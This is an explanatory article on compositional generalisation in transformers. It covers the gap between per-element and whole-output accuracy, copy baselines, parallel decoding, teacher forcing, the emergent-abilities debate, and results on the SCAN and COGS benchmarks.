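# Compositional generalisation in transformers: correct local predictions that do not form a consistent whole

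## What it means to get the parts right and the whole wrong

A neural network can predict nearly every element of a structured output correctly and still get the whole wrong. If a network has to colour a ten-by-ten grid to solve a puzzle and gets 99 of the 100 cells right, its local accuracy, the share of elements that are right, is 99%. Its whole-output accuracy, the share of outputs in which every element is right, is zero, because with one wrong cell the network has not solved the puzzle.

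Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, trained a small network on grid puzzles. On one type of puzzle, it got 99.33% of the cells right but only 17.75% of the whole grids. This local-global gap also appears in arithmetic, route-finding and written reasoning.

A network can get most cells right but few whole grids right for several reasons. It may have learned the rule for each cell but be unable to combine its answers into a consistent grid. It may never have learned the rule that mattered, since copying the input already gets most cells right when the solution changes only a few of them. The gap between the two percentages may also be misleading, because even a network with rare, unrelated errors will usually make at least one in a large grid.

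### How a transformer produces an output

Ingram and Merritt's network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in and produces sequences of tokens. The designers choose what counts as a token, such as a word or part of a word in a language model, a digit in arithmetic, a cell's colour in a grid, or a compass direction in a list of turns. The network turns each token into a list of numbers (512 of them in the original 2017 design) and adds numbers that mark the token's position. The lists then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an attention step updates each position's list using information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

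A forward pass is one trip through the model's layers, and its length does not depend on the problem. A six-layer network gathers and reworks information six times whether the grid is small or large. Ingram and Merritt, drawing on earlier theoretical work, equate a given number of layers with about as many parallel steps of computation. A model can get more steps by writing intermediate results (a chain of thought) before its answer, because each written token takes another pass and later passes can read what earlier ones produced.

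In next-token training, the network sees a sequence from the data and predicts, at each position, the next token from the correct tokens before it. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next. For a sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the quantity to raise is

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

which equals the log-probability of the entire sequence. So the objective does not ignore the whole. But every term assumes a correct past, and a long sum can look excellent while one decisive term is poor.

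Teacher forcing means giving a network the correct earlier tokens instead of its own predictions. Researchers use it in testing as well as in training, and it changes what a test score measures. Suppose a network is predicting a taxi route as a list of turns, and it wrongly predicts "east" at the third corner. Under teacher forcing, it receives the correct turn, "north", before it predicts the fourth, so the mistake counts as one wrong token. Without teacher forcing, the taxi is now on another street, and the network has to continue from a place that is not on the reference route.

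Giving a network the correct earlier steps during training can also affect what it learns. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, trained networks on chains of moves through small artificial worlds, each governed by a rule such as "left undoes right". When the input showed the true position after every move, the networks learned the moves in the training data but predicted moves missing from it no better than chance. When the input omitted those positions, the networks had to work out the combined effect of several moves, and their accuracy on the missing moves averaged 96% for three families of rules. Accuracy stayed poor for a fourth family, in which repeating a move several times leads back to the start.

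### Why systematic abilities need explaining

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts and rules that were learned separately. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that knows what "jump" and "jump twice" mean, and then learns a new action, "jax". If it can carry out "jax twice" without having seen the phrase before, it has generalised compositionally.

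Doubts about whether neural networks do this reliably are almost thirty years older than the transformer. The classic statement comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn: Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Marco Baroni's review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) gives the usual short version, that anyone who knows the rules needed to understand "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". (The 1988 sentences were "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John".)

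Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised English from an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because a reader can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this connection between ordinary linguistic abilities systematicity, and they explain it by saying that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" joins two noun phrases, then the grammar yields four sentences, including "John loves John", and nobody can master one without the others. Thought shows the same pattern, so they conclude that thoughts also have parts, and that the thought that John loves the girl has the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John.

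Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the connectionist networks of the 1980s did not build thoughts from reusable parts. A single unit might stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl, and a network could have that unit without having one for the thought that the girl loves John. They grant that an engineer can build a network with both units, but it is just as easy to build one with only the first, or one that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Nothing in the design rules out what they call a punctate mind, one whose abilities are unconnected. Since such minds do not occur, they argued, connectionism could at best describe how a brain implements a system of symbols.

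Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge is about what an architecture guarantees, and test scores can settle only part of it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table of all four behaves perfectly but gives no reason why every speaker should have all four and not three. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly separates systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerns the representations.

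Some critics accepted the demand and tried to meet it. Paul Smolensky proposed networks whose internal vectors bind a role, such as the one who loves, to a filler, such as John. Others replied that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) add that large language models have weakened the argument considerably. These models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, such as a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, and the remaining gap with people is "smaller than ever before". They also report that new architectures alone did not produce systematic generalisation, and they credit scale and suitable training instead. This is compatible with Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that the architecture does not enforce such generalisation,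 so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds.

Training a network directly for systematic behaviour can give uneven results. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer on many miniature languages, in which invented words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them, and presented the outcome as an answer to the 1988 challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas took the best of these networks, used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 new test phrases for the same grammar, and tried every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment on 51 phrases, under some assignments on 24 and under none on 25. It could learn a word meaning "repeat n times" for values of n between 2 and 8, the range in its training, though less well towards 8. It could not learn such a word for 1 or 9. Lake and Baroni's human participants never saw the new phrases,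 so the results compare the network with the rules of the grammar but not with people.

### Systematicity and productivity as tests

Researchers studying such behaviour need tests that isolate one kind of novelty at a time. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) introduces five tests, two of which matter most here. The systematicity test checks whether a model can recombine known parts and rules in pairings absent from training. The productivity test checks whether it can handle sequences longer than any in training.

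Hupkes and colleagues used an artificial language of nested string operations. For example, "append swap F G H , repeat I J" produces H G F I J I J, because "swap" exchanges the first and last letters, "repeat" doubles its string, and "append" joins the two results. For the systematicity test, they removed from training every instruction that contained any of four pairs of adjacent operations, including "append swap", though each operation still appeared in other combinations. For the productivity test, they trained on shorter sequences and tested on longer ones. An output counted as correct only if all of it was right.

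In tests by Hupkes and colleagues, the transformer scored 0.92 on ordinary items, 0.72 on the held-out pairs and 0.50 on the longer sequences. It made practically no mistakes on instructions with a single operation, so it had learned the individual operations. But accuracy fell even on ordinary items as instructions grew longer and more deeply nested, so the model probably scored low on the longer sequences partly because they were long, and not only because such lengths were new to it. The researchers took their settings from earlier work without tuning them, and they warn against treating the scores as general facts about transformers.

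Ontañón and colleagues tested smaller transformers on the held-out pairs, and whole-output accuracy rose from 0.434 to 0.770 once they changed how the network encodes positions, gave it a way to copy input tokens directly and made it larger. Position encoding mattered even more for adding numbers. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, a two-layer transformer with the original encoding got 0.5% of nine- and ten-digit sums right, while one with an encoding based on the distance between tokens got 98.8%. The same change barely helped when the network had to write out a long sequence twice, raising accuracy from zero to 1%. A poor score on longer inputs can therefore come from a design detail that suits one task but not another.

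### Assembly failure and failure on held-out combinations

The literature on compositionality often conflates two problems. In an assembly failure, a model cannot produce a correct whole even on the kinds of problem it trained on. In a failure on held-out combinations, a model does well on the combinations it trained on but badly on others, even though every part of those others appeared in training. One can tell the two apart by looking at where the test problems come from.

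Ingram and Merritt gave their network 400 examples of each type of grid puzzle and tested it on new grids from the same generating program. On 210 of 302 types, it got more than 80% of cells right but solved fewer than 10% of grids. The failure is clearest on a task with no partial answers to score. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a list of links between points and asked whether two of the points were connected. Even with fresh examples of the same problem at every training step, a model with ten million weights did not learn in 100,000 steps to tell one ring of fourteen points from two rings of seven. The input included every link, but the model did not learn to combine them.

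Written reasoning can also be sound at each step and wrong as a whole. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions that require several facts, along with the facts themselves. In 145 of 2,598 responses, the evidence supported every step, but the steps either addressed the wrong question or did not lead to the answer given. For instance, a model might establish which of two directors was born first, then name the other director's film.

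Testing whether a model fails on held-out combinations requires a deliberate split between training and test data. Ontañón and colleagues note that most of their twelve datasets become trivial without one, because most transformers reach nearly 100% accuracy when training and test items come from the same source. SCAN and COGS, benchmarks in which a model turns sentences into commands or logical formulas, rely on such splits. The same category includes the missing moves in Detkov and Thomson's artificial worlds and tests in which a model must chain two facts it learned separately.

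Transformers can succeed on held-out material, and this is easier to verify in small models because nobody can check everything in a large model's training data. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer learning a rule from a truth table, which lists the output for each possible input pattern. The training signal left out one entry wherever it occurred. The network still recovered that entry, with accuracy of up to 100%, because the rest of the signal constrained it indirectly.

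Some cases fall under both headings. Long multiplication tests assembly when the numbers are as long as those in training, and productivity when they are longer. Taxi routes are harder to classify. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and they usually found the shortest path between two points. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets that could not exist, and the models' routes broke down when detours forced them off the expected path. The flaw was in the map, but it showed in the routes only on unfamiliar trips.

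## How much whole-output failure small errors explain

Suppose a network gets each cell of a grid right with probability 98%, and a mistake in one cell makes a mistake elsewhere neither more nor less likely. It gets two given cells right with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and three with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98. In general, if each of n elements is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

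whole-output accuracy = pⁿ.

The independence baseline assumes that errors in different cells are independent. Under this assumption, a network that gets 98% of cells right gets about 13% of 10-by-10 grids fully right, and about one in 80 million 30-by-30 grids. To get half of the larger grids fully right, it would need to get 99.92% of cells right.

Small, independent errors can produce a large gap between accuracy on parts of an output and accuracy on whole outputs. On one puzzle type, Ingram and Merritt's network got 99.33% of cells right but only 17.75% of grids. Independent errors would produce those scores if the grids had about 257 cells each, or roughly 16 by 16.

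### Why real errors depart from the baseline

If some outputs are harder than others, whole-output accuracy is higher than pⁿ. Suppose a network gets every cell right on half of its ten-by-ten grids and 96% of cells right on the other half. Its local accuracy is 98%, but it gets 51% of the grids right instead of the 13% that pⁿ gives, because the mistakes are concentrated in the hard grids.

If some positions are harder than others, whole-output accuracy falls below pⁿ. For example, a network that always gets the same two cells of a 100-cell grid wrong has a local accuracy of 98% but never gets a whole grid right. Smaller differences in difficulty also lower whole-output accuracy, because a product of probabilities with a given average is largest when they are all equal.

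Local accuracy alone therefore puts only loose limits on whole-output accuracy. With 100 elements per output and a local accuracy of 99%, whole-output accuracy can be anywhere from 0%, if every output has one mistake, to 99%, if all the mistakes are in 1% of the outputs. The baseline is 37%.

That 37% figure also appears in a well-known argument that language models must fail at long texts: if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, 100 tokens are all right only 37% of the time, and longer texts fare far worse. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens are not alike. They split a text of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely settle:

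P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context.

For example, suppose a 100-token answer has nine key tokens with a 10% error rate, and the other tokens have a 0.1% error rate. The average accuracy is 99%, and the whole answer is right 35% of the time, close to the 37% that a uniform 1% error rate would give. If a 1,000-token answer still has only nine key tokens, it is right 14% of the time, whereas the uniform rate would give 0.004%. So raising per-token accuracy from short outputs to the power of a longer length is not a safe way to predict whole-answer accuracy. Arbuzov and colleagues ran no new experiments, and they acknowledge that the two error rates still need measuring together on one benchmark. Their suggestion that the number of key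 tokens grows more slowly than output length is a hypothesis.

### The copy baseline

A network may also reach high local accuracy by doing something much easier than the task. If a puzzle's rule recolours two cells of a ten-by-ten grid, a network that copies the input unchanged gets 98% of the cells right but does not solve the puzzle. The copy baseline is the local accuracy a network gets by copying the input or by predicting the most common value everywhere.

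Padding raises the copy baseline further. Many networks need inputs of one size, so researchers surround small grids with blank cells. If the correct answer is a five-by-five grid on a 30-by-30 canvas, 875 of the 900 cells are blank, and a network that outputs only blanks gets 97.2% of cells right.

In *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic*, Thoms, Veldkamp and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters. ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, each with a few worked examples. Their solver compressed every grid into 128 numbers, subtracted the numbers for an example's input from those for its output to get a "rule", and added that rule to the numbers for the new input. They scaled small grids up towards 30 by 30 and filled any remaining space with zeros, which also represent black, the usual background.

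On 400 puzzles not used in training, the solver coloured 70.84% of cells correctly, or 33.25% when black cells were excluded. Given three attempts at each puzzle, it solved eight. Of the puzzle features Thoms and colleagues examined, the strongest predictor of cell accuracy was how closely the example outputs resembled their inputs. They take this to mean that such puzzles have simpler rules, but the same pattern would be expected if copying the input gets most cells right. The solver was not a transformer, but the same scoring problem arises with any network.

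Ignoring the background is also a problem, because a solver is then not penalised for wrongly painting over black cells. It is safer to report the copy baseline beside the local accuracy, or to score separately the cells that the rule changes.

### Three causes of the same scores

If a network gets 98% of the cells right in 900-cell grids but almost never gets a whole grid right, it averages about 18 wrong cells per grid. These errors could arise in three quite different ways.

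The network may have learned the rule but still make scattered errors. The wrong cells, 18 on average, would then fall in different places in each grid, and their number would vary about as much as if each cell independently had a 2% chance of being wrong.

Or the network may never have learned the rule that mattered. If the rule changes 18 cells and the network copies the input, it gets exactly those 18 wrong in every grid. The missing rule may even affect only one element. For example, the final answer to a long calculation might be its only hard token, so a network could get every other token right without being able to do the calculation.

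Each cell's colour may also be reasonable by itself but inconsistent with the others. Suppose a 36-cell shape is all red in half the training examples and all blue in the other half. A network that colours each cell red or blue independently, with equal probability, will get 18 cells wrong on average. The chance that all 36 cells match is about one in 34 billion.

The remedies also differ. Fixing scattered slips requires more accuracy or a way of checking, whereas a missing rule requires different training or a different network. Contradictions may be fixable just by changing how the same network produces its output.

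Taking the majority answer from several attempts can help distinguish scattered slips from a missing rule. Slips tend to differ between attempts, so voting removes many of them, but a model that lacks the rule tends to fail the same way each time. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a model will make. Another check, which Vafa and colleagues used with their taxi networks, is to add random errors to correct outputs at the model's own error rate and compare the results.

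### When every element is plausible and the whole is impossible

A simple example of contradiction is an output of ten digits that must be all 0s or all 1s, with both equally likely. The correct probability of a 1 at each position is 50%. A network that has learned these probabilities perfectly but picks each digit independently produces all 0s with probability (1/2)¹⁰ and all 1s with the same probability. Its output is therefore valid with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/512.

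Now suppose the network generates the digits in order, taking the earlier digits as input each time. The first is still a coin toss. If it comes out as 1, the correct probability of a 1 at the second position is 100%, and so on to the end, so every output is valid.

More training cannot repair the independent version, because its odds at each position are already correct. *ParallelBench* (2025) states this as a lower bound: the minimum error, even for an optimal model, grows with how strongly the tokens chosen together depend on one another. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model that picks words in order produces "Harry Potter", while one that picks both words at once rates "Harry Wars" most likely. This could happen if the true options were "Harry Potter" at 40%, "Star Wars" at 30% and "Clone Wars" at 30%, since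 "Harry" is then the most likely first word and "Wars" the most likely second.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, isolated the effect by using no trained network. They defined an exact probability distribution over blocks of eight binary digits, in which one check digit records whether the sum of the other seven is odd. When they sampled each digit independently, using the exact probabilities for its position, nearly 50% of the blocks broke the rule, as expected if the check digit were a coin toss. The error disappeared when they sampled whole blocks from the same distribution.

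One could also generate the digits independently and discard the bad outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the strength of the dependence between the elements. For the ten-digit example, their formula gives 512 attempts, the same as above.

The problem matters in practice for masked diffusion models, language models that start from a blank sequence and fill in several tokens at each step. In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) measure token error rate, which reflects how probable each token is on average, and sequence error rate, the share of generated sequences that the true language could never contain. They prove that for a simple class of artificial languages, the number of steps needed for a near-optimal token error rate does not grow with the length of the text.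 However, they also construct a language in which more than half of the generated sequences are invalid unless the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the length.

The experiments used transformers trained on a million sequences from such languages. The diffusion models matched token-by-token models of the same size and design on the token measure after about 64 steps. After 2,048 steps, the diffusion models still produced some invalid sequences, while the token-by-token models produced none.

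### Scores with and without the correct past

A model that writes one token at a time can use its earlier tokens, but those tokens may be wrong. Teacher forcing avoids this problem by giving the model the correct earlier tokens. When the model generates text, it has to continue from its own output, which researchers call free-running.

The two conditions can give very different local accuracies. Suppose a model writes 100-token answers and gets each token right with probability 99% as long as everything before it is correct. Suppose also that after one mistake it never recovers, and every later token is wrong. Under teacher forcing its local accuracy is 99%. Free-running, it is

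(0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 100 ≈ 0.63.

Whole-output accuracy is 37% both with and without teacher forcing. If each problem has one correct answer and the model always picks its likeliest token, the two conditions are identical up to the first mistake, so the model gets the same answers fully correct in both. Teacher forcing can therefore inflate only local accuracy, which widens the gap between local and whole-output accuracy.

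When many answers are acceptable, teacher-forced and free-running tests measure different things. A teacher-forced test marks a legal turn as wrong if the reference route goes another way. A free-running test can check whether the model's whole route is legal, which is usually what a user cares about.

Zhang and colleagues express the distance between a model's outputs and the true distribution as the sum of the model's errors at each position, averaged over the beginnings that the model itself writes. An early mistake can produce a beginning that the model never saw in training, where its predictions may be worse. This worry, known as exposure bias, goes back to work by Samy Bengio and colleagues in 2015.

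How much mistakes compound depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues had a small language model continue 100 prompts and compared its prediction at each step with that of a model 14 times larger. The small model's error depended mainly on how uncertain the next token was, and earlier errors had only a secondary effect. But mistakes do less damage in ordinary prose than in arithmetic. On ten-digit addition, a masked diffusion model got 69% to 84% of sums right across four settings when it filled in the answer from left to right, and 89% to 99% when it started with the tokens it was most confident about. The leading digits depend on carries from the right, so a model that starts on the left has to commit to them before it has worked out the carries.

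### Does exact-match scoring create sudden abilities?

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about how language models improve as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that these abilities usually seem to appear suddenly because of how the models are scored.

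Schaeffer and colleagues start from the observation that a network's average error per token falls smoothly as the network grows. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability of about pᴸ. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 50% to 70% raises exact match only from 3% to 17%, while raising p from 70% to 90% raises exact match to 59%. On a test with few questions, a small model may score zero, so the ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models. In a footnote, they admit that the formula's assumption of independent errors across tokens is false, and defend it as an approximation that reproduces the published curves.

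"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest sizes when the answer had four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as expected if each of an answer's L tokens is independently correct with probability p, so that the whole answer is correct with probability pᴸ. In the BIG-Bench task collection, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match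 and multiple-choice accuracy.

This is good evidence that exact match can make gradual progress look abrupt, but weaker evidence that the models were gradually learning to do arithmetic. A model can get partial credit for a product by getting its first or last digit right, which is much easier than multiplying, so a smooth curve may only show that the models were gaining easier abilities.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar objection to the Brier score, the smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The Brier score is the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose one model always puts all its probability on option A and another always gives each of four options 25%. Neither model uses the question, but if the correct answers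 are evenly spread, the first averages 1.5 and the second 0.75. The paper also reports that performance on two large multiple-choice exams improves sharply once training loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous measures.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides the most direct test for whole outputs. It replaced exact match with a continuous equivalent, the loss on the worst token in the answer, given the correct tokens before it. Many copies of a network were trained on addition, differing only in random seed, and tested on lengths outside the training range. Their continuous scores fell into separate clusters, whereas they should have spread out evenly if the jumps came only from thresholds. This suggests that some copies had found a rule that carried over to the new lengths and others had not.

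*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also raises a practical objection. People usually care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a program works, and nobody may think of the smooth measure until after the jump. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since other studies have found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in networks' internal representations. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the network.

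## Translating sentences into commands and logical forms

Exact match is also the usual score in the tests that made compositional generalisation an experimental subject. In these tests, a network translates short English sentences into sequences of symbols. A small grammar generates all the sentences, so researchers can choose combinations of words and ensure that they never appear in the training data.

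### SCAN: commands for a robot

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands for an imaginary robot. The commands use 13 words, and their translations use six actions. "Jump right" becomes RTURN JUMP, and "jump around right", which tells the robot to jump after each quarter of a full turn, becomes RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever they apply to, and "and" joins two commands.

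Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and updates a running state. When they split the commands randomly into training and test sets, the best network translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. A network trained on only 4% of the commands translated about 93% of the rest correctly.

The results were much worse when test commands differed systematically from training commands. In the length split, training commands needed at most 22 actions and test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right. In the new-primitive split, the training data included "jump" only as a command on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best network got 1.2% of test commands such as "jump twice" right.

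Yet when Lake and Baroni replaced "jump" with "turn left" in the same experiment, the best score was 90.3%. The likely reason is that LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, so a network is trained on examples that combine that action with others, whereas JUMP occurs only as the translation of the lone word "jump". The networks' internal states fit this explanation. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, "run" scored 0.73 with "look", but the command closest to "jump" scored only 0.15. So the network could apply "twice" to the verbs it knew, but it had not learned to treat "jump" as the same kind of word. After Lake and Baroni added eight combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

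*Generalization without Systematicity* concedes that seeing "jump" only on its own may be too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Transformers did no better at first. Ontañón and colleagues tried many design variations, and none got more than 2% of the "jump" commands right. However, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, cite a 2022 study in which Patel and colleagues added new verbs to SCAN's training data and found that networks could then use "jump" in new commands.

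### COGS: new words and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to ordinary English. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that x₁ is a cat, x₂ is an event of smiling, and x₁ is the one who smiles in it. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero. The training set has 24,155 examples and 21 deliberate gaps, and the test for each gap has 1,000 sentences.

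Eighteen of the gaps test lexical generalisation, which means using a known word in a known structure where that word has not appeared before. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as the subject of a sentence, and the test includes it as the object in "The baby liked the hedgehog." *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates.

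The other three gaps test structural generalisation, in which the sentence pattern is new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects at test ("The cake on the table burned"). The remaining two test deeper nesting of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") and of phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table"). Training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, and test sentences have three to twelve.

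Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences. The transformer averaged 35% on the gaps and scored zero or close to it on every structural gap. Making it five times larger did not help. Training the transformer on 100 examples of each new word instead of one improved its lexical scores.

Unrelated slips in long outputs cannot explain the failure on nesting. Of the errors on deeper nesting, 90.3% came from a network ending its output too early, and only 0.5% had the right structure with wrong numbers. Length was also part of the difficulty, since even on ordinary test sentences the transformer got only 13% right when the answer was longer than 95 tokens.

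### Longer training and other small changes

The 35% accuracy depended largely on how Kim and Linzen trained the network. They followed the standard practice of ending training once the loss on ordinary sentences stopped improving. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) used the same code without this rule, and accuracy on the gaps rose to 65%. The network had already mastered the ordinary sentences, so the loss on them did not show that it was still getting better at new combinations.

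Csordás and colleagues reached 81% by also changing how the network scales its word and position vectors, keeping the learning rate constant and dropping one standard training aid. They found the original result fragile because the same code scored 2.5% with a different random seed. On the string operations that Hupkes and colleagues used, training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25 raised accuracy from 72% to 87% on held-out pairs and from 50% to 65% on longer sequences. Distance-based position encoding and reusing the same weights in every layer brought the two scores to 96% and 85%.

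SCAN and COGS have no separate set of held-out combinations for tuning, so researchers can only find out which settings generalise by looking at results on the test itself. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that this risks overfitting and ask designers of future tests to supply a second held-out set for tuning.

Ontañón and colleagues studied how a transformer's design affects its accuracy on COGS. Many words in a logical form also occur in the sentence, and adding a mechanism for copying input tokens raised a small transformer's accuracy from 17.7% to 52.0%. Their largest gain came from an intermediate representation, an easier output that a fixed procedure can convert into the required one. The network labelled each word of the sentence with five tags, such as its category and the word it depends on, instead of writing a formula. The best version reached 78.4%.

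Overall scores on COGS can mislead, because 18 of its 21 parts test lexical gaps. A network that gets all of these right and all of the structural parts wrong scores 85.7%. The tagging network scored 78.4%, but it got some of the structural parts partly right. It was correct on 29.9% of the sentences with modified subjects, 68.1% of those with deeply nested phrases and 23.3% of those with deeply nested clauses. However, it almost always failed on one of the lexical parts, in which a verb that appears only in isolation during training has to follow "to".

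The tagging network used only an encoder, the part of a transformer that reads the input. Ontañón and colleagues suggest that encoders can analyse these sentences correctly, but that the decoder, which writes the output one token at a time, may be unable to assemble a formula from the analysis.

### Knowing when to stop

A network that writes token by token ends its output with a special marker, so it has to decide when to stop as well as get the content right. To separate these two tasks, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, prevented the networks from producing the marker at test time and cut each output at the correct length. They also trained some networks on data without end markers.

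Newman and colleagues got their clearest results from new versions of SCAN's length split. The original split limits training commands to 22 actions, but "jump around left thrice" takes 24, so training can't include any command of this form. About 80% of the test commands contain one, so the split tests an unseen command pattern as well as length. Raising the limit to 26 actions puts the pattern in the training set. A transformer that had to decide when to stop then scored zero on exact match for the longer commands. It scored 76% when the researchers supplied the output length, and 82% if it had also trained without end markers, so it had learned most of the rules for translating commands.

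Newman and colleagues base their explanation on the internal states of recurrent networks. In networks that had to predict the end marker, the states were arranged by absolute position in the sequence, even where position was irrelevant. On sequences longer than those in training, the states moved outside the range reached in training or got stuck in the region associated with stopping. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, in sequences ten times longer than those in training, networks trained with end markers scored 60% to 68%, and those trained without them scored 86% to 98%.

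Csordás and colleagues traced the problem in transformers to the original position encoding, which gives each place in the sequence a fixed code. They tested a transformer with distance-based encoding and shared layers that predicted its own end marker. With a training length limit of 26, it got 100% of the longer commands right. With the original limit of 22, it got 20%, about the share of test commands without the pattern missing from training. These changes fixed the stopping problem, but the model still struggled to recombine parts in a new pattern.

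Deciding when to stop also matters less outside artificial languages. Newman and colleagues repeated their experiment on German-to-English translation and found no consistent advantage to leaving out the end marker, perhaps because real sentences contain other clues to length.

### Why new structures are harder than new words

Kim and Linzen took the structural failures as a sign that transformers lack a built-in bias towards sentence structure. Others have blamed the test. Moisio and colleagues discuss a 2019 paper in which Geiger and colleagues held that a test is fair only if training shows every operation applied to every kind of argument that appears in the test. By that standard, all three structural gaps in COGS are unfair. For instance, no training sentence has a subject with a modifier, so training never shows how to interpret a sentence with one. Moisio and colleagues think the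 standard is too strict, since people readily understand sentences whose structure is new to them. Kim and Linzen make a similar point about children, who probably do not hear modifiers in every position but still learn a general rule.

Some tests are unfair because the training data does not determine the correct answer. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) studied commands that a network carries out in a small grid world. A command may identify its target by its relation to another object, such as a red square that shares a row with a blue cylinder. In the test for deeper nesting, the phrase "that is" replaces the "and" that joins two conditions in the training commands. Conditions joined by "and" both describe the target, but after "that is" the second condition describes the object in the first. Nothing in the training data shows this difference,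 and their transformer scored 27.3%. After Sikarwar and colleagues changed the training data, transformers could handle the deeper commands. In the rest of the benchmark, a network given the correct target square produced the right moves in 99.9% of cases, so the errors lay in working out which object the command described.

*ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of the logical forms strongly affect scores, which also helps explain the structural gap in COGS. Modified nouns never come first in training, so a low-numbered variable such as x₁ almost never belongs to one. Adding filler words such as "um" and moving some objects to the front of the sentence raised accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 20.5%. Adding sentences such as "A man painting the spaceship froze" raised it to 24.7%.

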